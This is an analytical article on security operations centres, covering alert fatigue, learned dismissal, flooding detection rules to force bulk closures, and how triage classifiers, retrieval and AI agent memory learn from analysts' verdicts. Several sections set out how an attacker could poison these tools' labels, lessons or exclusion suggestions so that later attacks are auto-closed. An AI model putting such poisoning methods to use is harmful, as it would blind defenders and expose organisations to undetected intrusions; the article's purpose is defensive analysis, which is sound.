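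Layman and Roden suggest that the results conflict because detection may suffer only when true alarms are very rare. In their 86% false-alarm group, one alarm in seven was true, compared with one message in 100 in the email experiment's hardest condition. True alarms can be far rarer in real SOCs. Yang and colleagues linked only about one network alert in 10,000 to a successful attack. Extrapolating from 1% to 0.01% is risky, though, and software handles some of those alerts before a person sees them.

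The effort needed to check an alarm probably matters as well. In earlier experiments that Layman and Roden summarise, operators who knew that an alarm system was unreliable investigated its alarms more often when they could. When the system didn't give them enough information to check, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. The Wilmington participants had the evidence and a playbook in front of them and could decide in about 20 seconds. An analyst who needs three tools and a reply from the networking team would be much more tempted to guess.

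A flood may also not have the effect these experiments suggest. If all four hundred alerts come from the login rule, an analyst can set them aside as a group and examine the rest of the queue, where real threats are as common as before. None of the experiments compared a short queue with a flooded one, so the question remains open.

### Fatigue and learned dismissal

People often use "alert fatigue" for two different problems. A tired analyst becomes less careful with every kind of alert and may recover after a rest. Learned dismissal affects one category of alert, so a rested analyst can investigate everything else carefully and still close login alerts unexamined because they have always been harmless.

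Most research on analysts' wellbeing concerns the first problem. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue partly by a decline in decision quality beyond what a particular SOC can tolerate, and a SOC could measure that decline. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout in online security communities, checked 354,861 posts from 2018 to 2026 against a list of burnout symptoms. It warns that when experienced analysts leave, their colleagues take over the work and may detect less. However, forum posts don't show how their writers triage alerts. In the Wilmington experiment, the group with more false alarms did not report significantly higher workload or frustration, but an hour is too short to produce the exhaustion of months of shifts.

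Learned dismissal is more useful to an attacker because it persists after the flood ends. Garet P., in *False Positive Conditioning*, a practitioner's essay, describes it clearly. An alert fires 847 times in 90 days, always falsely. On day 91 it fires for a real intrusion, the analyst closes it in four seconds, and the intruder goes unnoticed for 11 days. The essay divides the process into stages:

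- **Days 1 to 10.** The analyst investigates each alert fully, for 8 to 15 minutes.
- **Days 11 to 30.** The analyst recognises the pattern and spends two or three minutes confirming the usual harmless explanation.
- **Days 31 to 90.** The analyst closes the alert on sight, in four to eight seconds.

Garet P. gives no data for these times and does not identify the organisation in the opening story. Garet P. also cites red-team reports by the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant without naming a specific report. The timeline is best read as an illustration of how the habit could form.

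Kersten and colleagues' observations support the middle stage better than the last. After about three months at the SOC, the analysts recognised common alerts and took shortcuts, but they typically still looked for a reason to dismiss each alert, such as a failed connection. They took a median of four steps even for harmless alerts. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher may have made them more careful, so they may close some alerts on sight on an ordinary day.

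Whether an analyst checks an alert quickly or not at all matters a great deal to an attacker. In one of the essay's scenarios, the attacker makes the same remote administration connection to the same internal machine once a day for six weeks. On day 43 they connect to a domain controller, a server that manages the organisation's accounts. An analyst who spends ten seconds reading the destination might notice the change, so the trick works reliably only if the analyst has stopped reading the alert.

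Laboratory studies show that people adjust to an alarm's record. In the earlier experiments that Layman and Roden describe, operators who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it about that often. An analyst, however, has to learn an alarm's reliability from experience. The Wilmington participants could have learned roughly how reliable their alarms were, since all the alarms were of one kind and 43 of 50 were false in one group. Participants decided faster as the session went on, but the researchers could not say whether they were learning the task or getting tired, and nobody had confirmed that the alarms they dismissed were harmless.

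A 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden also summarise, tested whether experience carries over. One group of participants trained on simulated alarms of which 52% were real threats, and another on a set with only 12%. Both groups then judged new alarms, 32% of them real. The group trained on the 12% set caught fewer threats and raised more false alarms. If they had just learned to dismiss alarms, they should have raised fewer false ones. They seem to have become worse at telling real threats from false alarms, perhaps because they had seen too few real threats. An attacker who fills a junior analyst's first months with false alarms might therefore weaken the analyst's general judgement without teaching them to ignore any particular alert.

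A SOC could look for learned dismissal in its own records. The essay suggests watching for an alert category whose average investigation time falls by more than half within 30 days without a change to the rule. No data supports that threshold either. Investigation time can also fall because an analyst has learned exactly which field to check. To tell skill from dismissal, the SOC would need to know what the analyst does when an alert in that category is real.

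Garet P. adds that the habit can spread by word of mouth. A new analyst asks about an unfamiliar alert, and a colleague replies, "it's always benign, just close it". The advice may be correct at the time, but the newcomer then closes these alerts without having investigated any, and so does the next person who asks. A triage model might later receive hundreds of matching labels from five analysts, all based on one person's investigation months earlier.

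## How an overfull queue becomes a set of labels

Suppose a SOC has ten analysts who each have six hours a day to examine alerts. At ten minutes an alert, they can examine 10 × 6 × 60 / 10 = 360 alerts a day. On a normal day 300 arrive, and each analyst finishes with an hour to spare. Then an attacker floods the login rule with 1,200 extra alerts, bringing the day's total to 1,500. The analysts can either examine 24% of them properly or spend 2.4 minutes on each.

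The team can close the login alerts in bulk in a minute, whereas examining the excess later would take 19 days. If the team examines 360 alerts on the day of the flood, 1,140 remain. Arrivals return to 300 the next day, which leaves time for 60 old alerts a day. By the time the team reached the last alerts, an intruder behind one of them would have had access to the network for almost three weeks.

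These inputs are invented, but they are fairly close to published figures. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of automated attack investigation, reports that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed manual investigation after software had filtered them and removed duplicates. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues also allow ten minutes for a low-severity alert in *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs: two for triage, five for analysis and three for documentation. They took these times from their own experience and had senior practitioners review them, because no standard measurements exist.

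An average of ten minutes per alert may be too low. Casoria and colleagues allow 30 minutes for a medium-severity alert and 60 for a high-severity one. In their baseline SOC, 208 alerts a day reach analysts and take about 69 hours of work. The ten analysts in the example have 60 hours a day between them, so with that mix of alerts they would fall behind even without an attack.

An analyst with 2.4 minutes per alert could do the triage and have 24 seconds left for everything else. Documentation alone should take longer than that, so a flood can degrade the written record even when analysts look at every alert.

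The timing of the flood matters as much as its size. The same 1,500 alerts spread over five days would be an ordinary week's work. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), which tries to forecast such peaks so that SOCs can add staff, also attributes overload to when alerts arrive rather than to what any single alert contains.

### When closing an alert unread makes sense

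Write p for the chance that an alert comes from an attack, L for the loss if the SOC misses that attack, and c for the cost of investigating. Closing the alert unread costs p × L on average. Investigating costs c and, if the analyst always recognises an attack, avoids the loss. So it makes sense to close the alert unread when

p × L < c

If the analyst would recognise the attack only with probability q, investigating is worth less, and the condition becomes q × p × L < c. A rushed look lowers q, so it is harder to justify than a careful one unless it also takes much less time.

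Researchers have weighed these costs before. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues wanted detection systems to pursue security goals while minimising costs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls triage cost-sensitive because a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation have different costs.

Casoria and colleagues estimate that a junior analyst costs about $59 an hour, including taxes and benefits, so ten minutes of work costs about $10. L, the loss from a missed attack, is much harder to estimate. Their main results don't need a figure for it because they assume that people catch all of a language model's wrong answers. If L is $100,000, the break-even chance is $10 / $100,000, or one in 10,000.

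Now suppose that 60 of the 300 normal alerts come from the login rule, and that one login alert in 2,000 is a real attack. The flood adds 1,200 harmless ones:

| | Normal day | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Login alerts | 60 | 1,260 |
| Expected real attacks among them | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Apparent p | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Expected loss per alert closed unread (p × L) | $50 | $2.38 |
| Cost of examining one alert | $10 | $10 or more |
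| Cost of examining all login alerts | $600 | $12,600 or more |
| Expected loss from closing all of them unread | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The analysts should investigate every login alert on the normal day, but close them all without investigating during the flood. The danger to the organisation is the same on both days, but the attacker has made looking for it take too much of the analysts' time.

The flood also raises c. On a normal day an analyst has time to spare, so investigating an alert costs little more than the analyst's wages. During the flood, examining one alert leaves another unread, so c must also include the expected loss from the unread alert. If that loss is $50, c rises from $10 to about $60, and even a login alert with the normal one-in-2,000 chance of being real is no longer worth examining. The flood can therefore lead analysts to close alerts unrelated to the rule the attacker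 is flooding.

So an analyst who closes the batch may be making a sensible decision with the information they have. But the calculation uses only an apparent p, which assumes that real attacks arrive at their usual rate. A sudden flood is itself a sign that somebody may be attacking. If the analyst thinks the flood has more than about a 12.6% chance of hiding a real attack, the expected loss exceeds $12,600 and examining all 1,260 alerts is worthwhile. An analyst who judges the alerts one at a time is unlikely to make this calculation.

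Examining all 1,260 alerts may also cost much less than $12,600. One search of the login server, which might take ten minutes, could show whether any of them involved a successful login. This works well when a single searchable fact separates harmless alerts from real ones, but badly when the analyst has to ask the networking team about each machine.

The rule also counts only the loss from the alert being closed. Closing a login alert unread during the flood saves about $7.60 ($10 of wages minus $2.38 of risk). If a tool learns from the closure, and each label adds more than $7.60 to the expected losses from later attacks, the closure isn't worth it. That added loss is very hard to estimate, and it falls on whoever is on duty months later.

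### A model of attacks on attention

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, built a mathematical model of attacks in which the attacker hides real attacks among many feints, which are harmless attacks meant to trigger alerts. Feints and real attacks arrive one after another. Each alert shows a category, such as the part of the system it came from, but not whether the attack behind it is real. A human operator inspects the alert and classifies the attack as a feint, real, or unknown.

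The operator's accuracy rises in steps with inspection time. The numerical example has a single step, so the operator never decides correctly before a threshold time τ and usually does after it. Without help, the operator drops the current alert as soon as the next one arrives, so an attacker can shorten every inspection by sending alerts faster.

Huang and Zhu's remedy is attention management. Software highlights only every m-th alert and makes the rest inconspicuous, for example by removing the sound or using a pale colour, so the operator has until the next highlighted alert to inspect the current one. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, the chance that an inspection lasts at least τ is

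P(enough time) = e^(−βτ) × [1 + βτ + (βτ)²/2! + … + (βτ)^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

In the flooded SOC, each analyst receives an alert every 2.4 minutes on average and needs ten minutes to inspect it, so βτ is about 4.2. An analyst who tries to inspect everything has enough time for only 1.6% of alerts. If the software highlights every sixth alert, the analyst has enough time for 76% of those, or 12.6% of all alerts, about eight times as many. If it highlights every tenth, nearly all inspections last long enough, but they cover only 9.9% of alerts. All three shares are below the 24% that an analyst working without pause could inspect (2.4 divided by ten), because an operator in the model who finishes early waits for the next highlighted alert. The model is also harsher than a normal SOC, where a new alert can usually wait while the analyst finishes the current one.

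In their example, Huang and Zhu assumed that 60% of attacks were feints and that an operator with enough time recognised every feint and 90% of real attacks. They defined severity as the chance that the operator does not reach a correct decision on an inspected alert, so it excludes alerts that the software hides. Severity fell to 0.04 as the software hid more alerts. That figure follows from the assumptions, since 40% of attacks are real and an operator with enough time still fails to recognise 10% of them (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04).

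The researchers' measure of risk includes a penalty for each alert whose type stays unknown. When that penalty was similar to the average reward for a correct decision, risk fell as the software moved from highlighting every alert to highlighting about every fourth, then rose as it highlighted fewer. When the penalty was much higher, it was best to look at as many alerts as possible, even badly.

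*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) extended the model to industrial control systems, such as those that run power plants. Here the operator can choose whether to switch to a new alert, and becomes less efficient when too many arrive during an inspection. The software uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to decide whether to play down the next one, two or three alerts, or none. It takes account of where the current alert came from and how critical it seems. The simulations covered 24-hour shifts with more than 10,000 alerts, in which an attack or feint arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average.

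The best strategy was to play down the next three alerts in every category. It reduced risk, expressed in dollars, by 16% to 20% depending on the category. For highly critical alerts from physical equipment, risk fell from $1,527 to $1,221. The software could not play down more than three alerts per category, so playing down more might have reduced risk further.

When the attacker's budget was fixed and feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks, attention management lost its advantage once feints made up more than 80% of the total. Under the researchers' budget of $270 a shift, an attacker who sends 80% feints can trigger an alert about every 3.6 seconds, while inspecting a real attack takes an average of 15 or 20 seconds. Hiding three alerts at a time does not free enough time at that rate. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the attacker did best with roughly equal numbers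 of each.

In both versions of the model, when alerts arrive at random, risk depends on the arrival rate multiplied by the time an alert takes to judge. An attacker could therefore overload the ten analysts with 1,500 ten-minute alerts or with 300 alerts that each take 50 minutes. The 300 longer alerts would hardly change the daily count, so a SOC that watches only the number of alerts could miss the attack.

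All these results come from simulations that had no human participants and assumed how the operator behaves. Real attacks are also far more common in the models than in practice, making up 40% of arrivals in the first paper's example. The 20% reduction is therefore a poor guide to what a SOC would gain. The results are more useful for showing that an overloaded analyst can miss less by deliberately ignoring some alerts.

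The models also differ from bulk closure in how they record an ignored alert. The first gives a hidden alert the verdict "unknown". RADAMS has separate labels for alerts the operator never inspected and alerts they didn't finish, and it puts both in a queue for later. Neither model records an unread alert as harmless, as a SOC analyst does when they clear the queue by choosing "false positive".

### A mislabelled attack and a well-labelled flood

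Bulk closure can produce two kinds of misleading label. One is a mislabelled attack, which occurs if an analyst closes all 1,260 login alerts as false positives and one of them came from a successful break-in.

Software that clears the queue can make the same mistake. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model decided which alerts analysts should see. It cut false positives from 32.7 a day to about 3, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 scored alerts that contained evidence of an attack, depending on the version. Some of these attacks had set off other alerts that stayed open, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected were left with no open alert, so analysts would not have seen them. A rule that let the model close an alert only when it reported high confidence and did not rate the risk as very high recovered 6 of the 17 but added 4.6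 false positives a day.

A mislabelled attack is hard to find among so many alerts, but it can be found because the login server still has a record of the successful login, which contradicts the label. If the SOC later discovers the intruder some other way, investigators will probably trace the break-in back to the alert and can then correct the label.

The usual summary statistics may hide the problem, though. Tsegai and colleagues measure the reliability of closures by their negative predictive value, the share of closed alerts that really were harmless. If an analyst closes 100 alerts and one is an attack, the value is 99%. If a flood adds 1,200 harmless alerts and the analyst closes those too, the value rises to 99.9%, although the analyst still missed the attack. Tsegai and colleagues also warn that a tool's workload figures mean little without its missed-attack rate, since a tool that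 dismissed every alert would create no work and miss every attack.

Bulk closure also produces a set of attacker-selected closures. None of the closed alerts in this set involved a successful break-in or any damage, so the negative predictive value is 100%. But the attacker chose which alerts the set would contain and how many, and the records don't show that the activity was hostile.

Correct labels can mislead. Suppose a quiet detection rule fired 40 times last year and four of the alerts were real attacks, or 10%. An attacker then triggers it 400 times without doing any damage. The records now contain four attacks in 440 alerts, or 0.9%, and every label is correct. The 0.9% is a poor guide to whether the next alert is real, because the attacker decides when the harmless ones stop. Someone who treats the records as a sample of normal traffic would miss this and conclude that the alert is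 almost always harmless.

The SOC can detect the attacker by looking at the alerts as a set. It might see 400 alerts on a rule that normally fires 40 times a year, or find that the alerts share an origin. Checking individual labels will not reveal the attacker, because a second analyst who reopened any of the 400 alerts would find no damage and would probably agree with the first. Reviewing a sample of closures might catch a mislabelled attack, but here it would only make the SOC more confident in the labels. No later incident leads investigators back to these alerts either, because none of them was the start of a break-in.

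Whether the labels are correct also depends on the SOC's definitions. Under Microsoft's categories, a stranger's failed password guesses are a true positive, so labeling them "false positive" would be an error that a reviewer could catch. The commercial SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied counted failed attacks as harmless, so the same label would be correct there. An attacker who imitates ordinary activity well enough can get an acceptable label under either system.

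Designers of triage tools sometimes explicitly exclude this problem. *REFINE* (2026), a framework for adapting an AI triage agent to a SOC's past decisions, takes its labels from whether analysts escalated or dismissed each alert. It doesn't treat these labels as the truth and allows for reasonable disagreement between analysts, but it assumes that nobody has manipulated the alerts or labels and that the alerts reflect genuine operational traffic. An attacker-selected set of alerts would violate that assumption even if the detection system raised every alert and the analysts labelled them honestly. *REFINE* also uses alerts from a single rule or scenario in each deployment, so a flood on that rule could make up much of its data.

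### What a closure record leaves out

According to Microsoft's instructions for closing an incident in Sentinel, the analyst must give a verdict and can add only a comment. The record therefore contains little about the analyst's situation.

| What a later reader might want to know | What the closing step captures |
|---|---|
| The verdict | One of five classifications |
| The reasoning | A comment, if the analyst writes a useful one |
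| Whether the analyst examined the alert | Nothing |
| How many other alerts closed in the same action | Nothing |
| How long the queue was | Nothing |
| Who caused the activity | Nothing, unless the classification or comment makes it clear |

Someone could reconstruct part of this from other records. If the logs show that one analyst closed 400 incidents in the same minute, the analyst could not have examined each one in that time, though they might have done so earlier. A training set that contains only alert details and verdicts would not include the closing times.

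More detailed codes help. Expel's *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections*, a guide from a security company, lists 15 reasons for closing an alert or investigation. One of them, "Attack failed", means that an attacker tried something but compromised nothing. An analyst who chose it for the four hundred failed logins would record that they were hostile but did no damage. Another code, "IT misconfiguration", covers harmless activity caused by a technical problem. Expel's example is failed logins after an automated password change, so the same alerts could fit either code. Expel requires analysts to verify that the activity was not malicious before they choose "IT misconfiguration", but they have no time to do this during a flood.

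Some codes also accurately mark alerts that nobody has judged. Sentinel has "Undetermined" and Expel has "Inconclusive". The verdict list of OCSF, a shared format for security data, includes "Disregard" and "Insufficient data" as well as "Benign" and "False positive", according to documentation that lmodel publishes. Expel also has "Suppressed Threshold Exceeded" for alerts that close automatically because an investigation has reached its limit, so the record at least shows that volume caused the closure. An analyst clearing a queue by hand could use "Undetermined" in the same way, but might prefer a verdict that makes the work look finished.

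The reason an analyst selects when resolving an alert can affect what a tool learns. Palo Alto Networks' *Resolution reasons for incidents and alerts* (2024) says that Cortex XSIAM users must give a reason when they resolve an incident or alert, and that true-positive and false-positive resolutions help the product identify real threats. An analyst who picks "false positive" for a batch of unread alerts therefore also gives the product information about threats, whether or not they mean to.

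A detailed record can lose its detail later. If a SOC reduced Expel's codes to the two labels *REFINE* uses, "Attack failed" would probably become "dismiss", along with "Benign", "Testing" and "False positive".

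## How triage models and copilots learn from closed alerts

When an analyst closes four hundred login alerts as false positives, the dispositions can change a tool's later behaviour by four routes:

- **Retraining.** Engineers train a classifier on past alerts and verdicts, and the classifier scores new alerts.
- **Retrieval.** The tool searches for closed cases that resemble a new alert and shows them to an analyst or adds them to a language model's prompt.
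- **Memory.** The tool stores an analyst's correction and applies it to later alerts.
- **Silencing.** Software finds the rules, machines or users behind many false positives and suggests that somebody exclude them.

Some products combine several of these methods. Ndichu and colleagues write that analyst feedback from every stage of alert screening is used in later filtering, and they list robustness against attackers as one of the field's persistent gaps.

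### A classifier that follows analysts' verdicts

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the triage model that Sophos, a security company, uses in its SOC, which monitors many customers' systems. AACT predicts whether an analyst would include an alert in an investigation, a case that Sophos sends to the customer with advice on what to do. Alerts that analysts leave out of an investigation immediately get the label "benign". AACT therefore trains on the same label whether an analyst closed the alert after ten minutes of work or on sight.

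The main inputs are records of what analysts did with similar alerts. For each category of alert, AACT calculates

investigation rate = alerts that analysts investigated / alerts that analysts resolved

over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. If analysts resolved 60 login alerts last week and investigated three of them, the seven-day rate is 5%. AACT works this out for the customer concerned and again for all customers together. It does the same for every account, machine and address named in the alert and keeps the highest rate, because Sophos's experts thought that one recently suspicious account was reason enough to look. It also calculates how often analysts labelled such alerts malicious. The remaining inputs include the number of similar alerts in the past day, the time since the category last appeared, and how late in an attack the detected behaviour usually comes.

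A gradient-boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns these inputs into a probability. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before it reaches an analyst.

AACT therefore learns at two speeds. Retraining takes about 26 minutes of computing and changes how much weight the model gives each rate. The rates change without retraining, because a new verdict reaches the counts within five minutes. Turcotte and colleagues wanted this speed because the same address can be malicious one week and harmless the next. But a mistaken bulk closure can also affect the next alert before anyone reviews the closure. They acknowledge this risk and say that people usually correct wrong labels before the next training run, but that the labels can cause errors in live scoring until then.

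The customer's own investigation rate for the category influenced the score most. AACT missed 9.03% of the malicious alerts in a public set of about 2.7 million alerts from simulated networks. A simple rule based only on how often the category had been malicious in the past missed 12.44% while removing the same share of alerts. The category's history therefore accounted for most of AACT's performance, at least on this data, which had only 93 categories compared with 4,002 at Sophos.

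AACT has no input that names the category, so its trained model has no lasting bias for or against the login rule. The effect of a burst of closures on the rule's rates should disappear after 30 days, when the closures leave the longest window, though a steady stream would keep renewing it. If analysts have resolved no alerts of a category within the window, AACT sets the rate to zero, the same value as if they had dismissed every one, so an empty window does not by itself make the category look more suspicious. The classifier has to use other inputs, such as the time since the last such alert, to distinguish the two cases.

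The alert screen shows analysts a threat score from 0 to 10 and the features that most affected it, such as a high share of similar alerts that were investigated. Analysts can report a doubtful score directly to the developers. Correcting the old labels also corrects the counts based on them.

### What the 1.36% false-negative rate measures

Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. To measure that rate, Sophos sent human analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. The sample also supplied labels for later training, since Turcotte and colleagues exclude AACT's own closures from the training data so that the model doesn't learn from its own predictions.

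In the AACT paper, a false negative is an alert that should have been investigated but that AACT closed as benign. In the tests on stored data, the false-negative rate is the share of alerts needing investigation that the model missed. If the live figure uses the same definition, AACT closed about 14 of every 1,000 alerts that analysts would have investigated. For an average customer, this came to less than one wrongly closed alert a week.

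An alert counted as one that "should have been investigated" if the analyst who received it in the sample chose to investigate it. If that analyst also dismissed a real attack, AACT's closure counted as correct. The rate therefore measures how well AACT agrees with analysts, and it could even improve if a flood led both to ignore login alerts.

The sampling also makes a problem in one category hard to see. Sophos gave each category equal weight in the sample so that rare kinds of alert were represented, and about 2,200 categories made up nearly all of its alerts. If AACT began to close every login alert, the overall rate would hardly change, and somebody would have to check that category's figures to notice.

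Mistakes that analysts and AACT share can still come to light in other ways. Customers report most mislabelled alerts, according to Turcotte and colleagues. When AACT wrongly closed an alert, the same security event had usually set off another alert that AACT left open. The two exceptions in the six months were discovered only afterwards, and both resulted from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. These cases are the closest published evidence from a working SOC to the suspected attack, because wrong human verdicts led a triage model to close alerts about real security events and left no other alert about those events open. But nothing suggests that an attacker caused the wrong verdicts, and two cases among millions of alerts are too few to show much about how often an attacker could succeed.

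The researchers considered a deliberate version, in which an attacker keeps imitating activity that produces benign alerts and tricks analysts into labelling it benign. They accept that the model would then fail, but call the risk low because a sophisticated attacker is more likely to avoid setting off the detectors at all. That argument is fair where avoidance is possible, but weaker for an attacker who can't avoid a particular rule, such as one that counts failed logins. The researchers also treat the analyst's label as a mistake, but the rates would fall just as far if the analyst correctly closed harmless activity.

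### Weekly retraining at Microsoft

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a more conventional kind of retraining. Guided response recommends grading each incident in Defender as a true positive, false positive or benign positive. Microsoft sells it as part of a copilot, but the grades come from a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) rather than a language model.

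The model trains on incidents that customers' analysts have graded, from the past 7 to 180 days depending on the region. The inputs include the organisation and the detectors that fired, so the model can learn that a particular SOC usually dismisses alerts from a particular detector. If an incident contains alerts with different grades, it takes the majority grade, and a tie counts as a true positive. Training runs weekly, so a wrong grade may take several days to affect the model, but in some regions it can then remain in the training data for six months.

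Before a new model replaces the old one, the software checks that its performance is within a few percentage points of the old model's. The test incidents come from the same graded data as the training set, so labels from a flood would end up in both. A model that had learned to dismiss the flooded pattern would therefore score well on the test.

Guided response only makes recommendations, which the analyst can overrule. It shows one only when the expected accuracy is at least 90%, which is the case for 41% of incidents. An analyst who accepts a recommendation without checking it adds another matching label to the data for the next training run. Sophos sends samples to people to break this loop, but Freitas and Gharib describe no equivalent.

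They say the model rarely grades a true positive as one of the two harmless categories, with a frequency of 2.4%. That figure comes from a regional test in which the model made this error on 220 of 9,160 incidents. But only 1,149 of the 9,160 were true positives, so the model called 19% of the true positives harmless. Customers should see fewer such errors, because the test included predictions that the live tool would withhold as too uncertain.

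The "true" grades in this test were again analysts' own verdicts. Microsoft released a large set of them as GUIDE, which covers about one million incidents from 6,100 organisations over two weeks. Freitas and Gharib call these labels ground truth, but they found that 81% of the model's errors involved the benign-positive grade. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, which leads analysts to use the grade inconsistently even within one SOC. A triage model trained on GUIDE will reproduce those inconsistencies, along with any mistakes analysts made in closing real attacks. Because the data set is a fixed copy, a new flood can't add more bad labels to it.

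### Finding similar closed cases

Guided response also shows analysts up to five earlier incidents that resemble the current one. It gives each incident a fingerprint based on which detectors fired, and compresses its other features into a short list of numbers. For a new incident, it searches the same organisation's last 180 days in this order:

1. Incidents with the same fingerprint and the same recommended grade.
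2. Incidents with the same fingerprint but a different grade, if there are fewer than five so far.
3. Incidents whose numbers are very similar, if there are still fewer than five.

If the model recommends "false positive", the search first looks for past cases with that grade. An analyst who wants a second opinion then sees five precedents that seem to confirm the recommendation, partly because the search selected them for agreeing with it. Microsoft's security researchers checked suggestions for 1,000 incidents and judged 94% relevant, but they were assessing whether the cases were alike, not whether the old verdicts were correct.

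A copilot can use the same kind of search to build its prompt. It retrieves a few closed cases, adds them and their verdicts to the new alert, and asks the language model for a verdict. The examples can influence the answer without any change to the model. A closed case can take effect as soon as it enters the searchable store, and it stops having an effect when somebody deletes or corrects it or when it becomes too old. If the SOC keeps a copy of each prompt, an investigator can see exactly which cases the model received. Tracing a random forest's score back to its training labels is much harder, because no single label explains the score.

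Some language-model tools deliberately avoid learning from closed alerts. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a group of cooperating agents that investigate alerts by searching logs and user records. The researchers switched off shared state between alerts to prevent leakage between cases, so the agents would treat a repeated alert as new no matter how many times an analyst had closed it.

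### Storing corrections as memory

Microsoft announced the public preview of its Phishing Triage Agent in an August 2025 blog post, *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025). The agent has since become the Security Alert Triage Agent and also handles some cloud and identity alerts, including those for password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. It closes what it judges to be false alarms and leaves real threats open for an analyst.

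Analysts can teach the agent, but only about email and collaboration alerts. According to Microsoft, the analyst changes the agent's classification, writes a reason in ordinary language, and selects an option to use the feedback for teaching. The agent turns the reason into a "lesson" and shows it to the analyst. It also checks whether the feedback is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent can use it as supporting evidence when a similar email arrives. If the analyst doesn't select the teaching option, saving the new classification only creates a record for auditors.

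This agent would therefore be unlikely to learn anything from a phishing flood. If it closes the attacker's messages as harmless, nobody has a reason to correct it. If it flags them, an analyst in a hurry can change the verdicts without giving the agent feedback. The agent accepts feedback only once per alert, so teaching it from four hundred alerts would mean writing separate feedback for each one.

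One lesson can be enough, though. Suppose an analyst examines several file-sharing messages from an outside company, finds them legitimate, and writes that such messages from that company are legitimate. An attacker who later takes over an account there would benefit from the lesson, no matter how few messages they had sent before.

The conflict check might also keep an old mistake in place. An analyst who tries to teach the opposite of a stored lesson gets a conflict message and has to rewrite the feedback or get the old lesson rejected. Rejecting a lesson requires the Security Administrator role, which a junior analyst is unlikely to have. Bad lessons are easy to trace, though, because the agent's feedback page lists each lesson with its original wording, submitter, date and the alert that prompted it. Administrators have to reject them one at a time because the page has no bulk management.

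### A click compared with an explanation

The vendor Stellar Cyber ranks analyst feedback by how much it can teach. A bare click on "False Positive" is at the bottom. Near the top is an explanation such as "FP because powershell.exe is patch automation on this host". (PowerShell is a Windows command tool that both administrators and attackers use.)

When an analyst dismisses an alert with a click, the software has to work out what made it harmless, which could be the rule, the account, the machine or the time of day. AACT counts the verdict toward the alert's category and everything named in the alert, so dismissing one patching alert makes the whole category look slightly safer. If the analyst instead explains the dismissal by naming the program, its purpose and the machine, a tool can apply the explanation to that machine only. A colleague can also check whether the machine runs patches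 this way.

Stellar Cyber tested a memory built from such explanations on 150 alerts from a production environment. Several AI reviewers and a human expert supplied reference verdicts. The company then stored a correction for each alert that its product had originally got wrong and ran triage on those alerts again. About 13% of the verdicts on them were correct without the memory and 52% with it.

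These are a vendor's internal figures, and the company warns that it is still checking whether the effect extends to everyday traffic. The test compared explanations with no memory at all, not with clicks. The tool was re-judging the alerts on which it had received corrections, and it was still wrong on nearly half of them. The result therefore shows that it can remember an answer, but not that it can apply the answer sensibly to new cases. Every stored correction agreed with the reference verdict, so the test does not show how much a mistaken explanation would mislead the tool.

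Mistaken explanations may be common. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, most correct verdicts lacked a valid explanation, so a tool's memory could easily store a bad reason for a good verdict. A vague reason can also do more damage than closing an alert with a click, because a reason such as "Failed logins on this page never lead to anything" would apply to a later attack as well as to the noise. During a flood, however, few analysts have time to write explanations, which may limit what a tool that requires them can learn.

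A record of the investigation would be more informative than either. Wei and colleagues collected records of several thousand investigations, including each action the analyst took, the searches they ran and the results. In data like this, an alert closed on sight would have a verdict but no steps before it, so whoever trains the model could leave it out.

### Learning what to silence

The other routes change how a tool judges an alert. Silencing can prevent the alert from appearing at all.

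Sumo Logic sells a SIEM that groups related rule matches into an "insight", its term for a case that an analyst should examine. Sumo Logic's *Improve Rules with Insight Trainer* describes a dashboard based on how analysts closed insights over the past 60 days. Once a week it suggests lower or higher severities for rules and gives each rule a "tunability" score. Clicking the score lists the users and addresses for which an engineer might write an exception. Sumo Logic recommends exceptions over severity changes where possible, because a few users or machines can cause many false positives.

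A person must apply each suggestion before it takes effect, and the dashboard forecasts how the numbers of false positives and real cases would change. The forecast depends on the same closures as the suggestion, so it would not reveal a flood that analysts had labelled as harmless. Sumo Logic warns that the feature needs a balanced set of resolutions and may not work correctly if analysts close everything as "False Positive". The warning concerns unrealistic labelling, but closing alerts in bulk after a flood could produce the same imbalance. The weekly suggestions continue only if the customer adopts some at least every two weeks, which may encourage engineers to accept doubtful ones.

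Microsoft's Sentinel suggests exclusions for detection rules based on incidents that analysts labelled as false positives. Microsoft explains on its technology blog that machine learning looks for "a common denominator" among the users, machines and addresses in those incidents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule's page then lists the ones that correlate highly with false-positive closures. Clicking the plus sign beside one excludes it from future runs of the rule.

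This could suit an attacker who has taken over an employee's account. Noise from that account would have the account in common, so the suggestion could be to exempt it. If an engineer accepted, the rule would miss any later attack from the same account. For an attacker outside the network, the suggestion might be to exempt their own address, but an engineer should hesitate before exempting an unknown address from a security rule.

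Anybody who can edit a rule can easily read and remove an exclusion in it. It is harder to know that an exclusion needs removing, because an excluded account produces no alert from that rule. If a triage model ranks an attack low, by contrast, an alert still exists for somebody to find later.

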